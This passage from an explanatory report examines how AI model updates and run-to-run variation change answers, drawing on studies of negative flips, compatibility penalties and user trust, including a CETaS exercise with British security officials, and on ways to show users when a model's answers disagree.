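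Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples, then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The larger training set always gave a better model, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. To raise them, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_c = L + \lambda D$$

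Here $L$ is the usual penalty for errors, $D$ is an extra penalty for errors on examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $D$. Some compatibility could often be gained with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user. That suits the partner who trusts the assistant only on software companies, but it also gives each user a different system, and an auditor would have to test them all.

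### Lost answers in language-model updates

Language model researchers call it a negative flip when an update turns a right answer into a wrong one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong, which is $1 - C$. They studied updates of small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the updated model named the howler monkey.

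On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125 problems each. Each updated model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8 per cent of them. Much larger models may have fewer such failures.

Negative flips can also come from run-to-run variation. If an assistant has a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right and its runs are independent, two runs of the same version will have a compatibility score of only 0.9. Sheng and Lu reduce this variation with greedy decoding, though rounding can still change a few answers. They also describe Cacioli's argument that repeated sampling gives a more reliable measure than a single answer from each version. As with a repeated audit, the fund should compare the score across the update with the score between two runs of the old version.

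To limit the damage, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on to the new model, called a compatibility adapter, meant to keep the new model's gains while losing fewer of the old one's right answers. Sheng and Lu instead try to predict which answers will flip, so that software can send those questions back to the old model. For multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the most useful warning was the new model's low confidence. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely helped.

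These methods need access to the weights or internal probabilities, and the fallback also needs the old model to stay available. Customers of closed models usually have neither that access nor the old model. Changing other parts of a system can also make it wrong on questions it used to answer correctly. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies these negative flips after an engineer replaces only the software that retrieves documents.

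### What national security officials wanted from AI

The minister in the border case would probably want more than a consistent answer. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British officials respond to intelligence produced with AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a threat to an election, using fictitious results from an AI classifier.

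The officials scrutinised the AI's results much more than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted it more to detect that something had happened than to determine why. They thought such results could justify further investigation, but not high-stakes action on their own.

They were more willing to trust the AI when interpretable, non-AI sources supported the same conclusion. This preference is sensible because a diplomat's report and a classifier are likely to go wrong for different reasons. But the support has to be independent, unlike the two border reports that came from one customs official. Hughes and colleagues also warn that checking AI results by hand could use up the time the AI saves.

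Technical knowledge varied widely in the group. Participants who had it led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it, and one official "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". The exercise tested what made officials confident, not whether their confidence led to good decisions, and participants may have been more careful because researchers were watching. It also didn't present them with conflicting answers or an update, so we can only guess how they would react to the border assistant's changed answer.

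### Whether people get the same treatment

Human experts also disagree with themselves. An analyst who rereads the July file in August may reach a different conclusion because she is tired or reads the reports in another order. Organisations seldom notice, because nobody asks an analyst the same question 50 times, and an analyst who is asked again may remember her first answer and repeat it. In the New York trust case, the judge put his question to Copilot on three computers, but nobody had the expert witness redo the damages estimate from scratch.

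This makes machine inconsistency easier to see, and people may also judge it more harshly. Psychologists call the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than a person, "algorithm aversion". The British officials' extra scrutiny is consistent with this, though they were mainly worried about results they couldn't interpret. But Lee and colleagues' participants gave up correct answers as soon as an AI contradicted them. None of these studies compared an inconsistent AI with an equally inconsistent person. To do that, researchers could show people the same two conflicting assessments, tell half that an analyst wrote both and the other half that an AI did, and measure how many in each group still follow the advice.

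One reason to be stricter with a machine is that one model may advise thousands of people, so a change in it affects many decisions at once. Another is that an analyst who changes her mind can usually be questioned about it. But a ban on all variation would rule out systems that make fewer mistakes than the people they assist. Hughes and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical tools improved human decisions. A fair comparison would give analysts and the assistant the same past cases, with some repeated in disguise, and measure both accuracy and consistency.

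### When every answer is the same and wrong

Consistent answers can increase trust without good reason. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases. Participants submitted nine of those wrong answers, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in eight, but they changed their answer in only three. Some said they had become more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer.

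How much an auditor should trust a repeated answer depends on why the system makes mistakes. Suppose an assistant faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It always answers 900 of them correctly, always answers 50 incorrectly, and answers the other 50 at random. A single answer is right 92.5 per cent of the time. If the assistant gives the same answer five times in a row, the chance that it is right rises only to 94.6 per cent. Even a hundred identical answers would leave the chance below 95 per cent, because repeating a question cannot show whether it is one of the 50 that the assistant always gets wrong or one of the 900 that it always gets right.

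Disagreement is much more informative. The five answers will differ on about 47 of the 1,000 questions, and on those the assistant is only guessing. A partner who worked out those 47 herself would raise overall accuracy from 92.5 to 94.8 per cent.

Repeatable outputs make an auditor's work easier, but they hide the variation between answers that could warn a user that the model is uncertain. If a model gives "invest" a probability of 51 per cent and the software always picks the more likely word, the user will see the same recommendation every time and have no idea how close the decision was. Asking a second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and two models may agree because both have drawn on the same inaccurate web page.

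### Showing the variation and announcing updates

The most direct response is to show users more than one answer. Lee and colleagues found that comprehension improved with two passages but not with three, which supports showing two. They also used their data to simulate systems that were right between 50 and 98 per cent of the time. Two passages helped comprehension at every accuracy level, while three harmed it at most of them. People also did worse on the main question if they read a wrong passage first.

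The experiment tested whole passages, which take time to read. A short note that 44 of 50 runs answered "likely" might work better, but the experiment didn't include one. The software could also run each question several times in the background and show the alternatives only when the conclusions differ. In the example above, this would interrupt the user on about one question in 20 but require five times as many requests.

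A confidence score is even shorter, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores made users' trust more accurate without improving their decisions. If an assistant is 70 per cent confident in each of ten answers and three are wrong, the user knows to be careful but not which three to reject. The same paper cites a comparison of several ways to discourage reliance on language models. These methods reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not produce appropriate reliance overall.

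The evidence for links to sources is stronger. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. They would help more if more people used them, since 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta, the AI system in the experiment, was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't, though this may be partly because more careful people were more likely to click.

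Hughes and colleagues suggest that intelligence analysts reduce the technical details of an AI model to two measures, its accuracy and its historic consistency, and combine them into one rating for decision-makers. A minister could absorb a single rating quickly, but a model that is reliably wrong about one kind of question would score well on consistency. Keeping the two measures separate and restarting the record after each update would be safer. Hughes and colleagues also recommend offering technical details on request and short expert briefings before important decisions. The officials in the exercise wanted both, but the study did not test them.

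None of these experiments tested whether announcing an update helps. Bansal and colleagues think that a good explanation of how a model has changed could help users adapt. If the provider told the partner only that accuracy had risen from 80 to 90 per cent, she might trust the assistant more on software companies, where it had become worse. She needs to know which kinds of case it now gets wrong. The provider probably can't tell her, because it doesn't know which answers she had learned to rely on. The fund can find out by running both versions on old accounts it has already checked.
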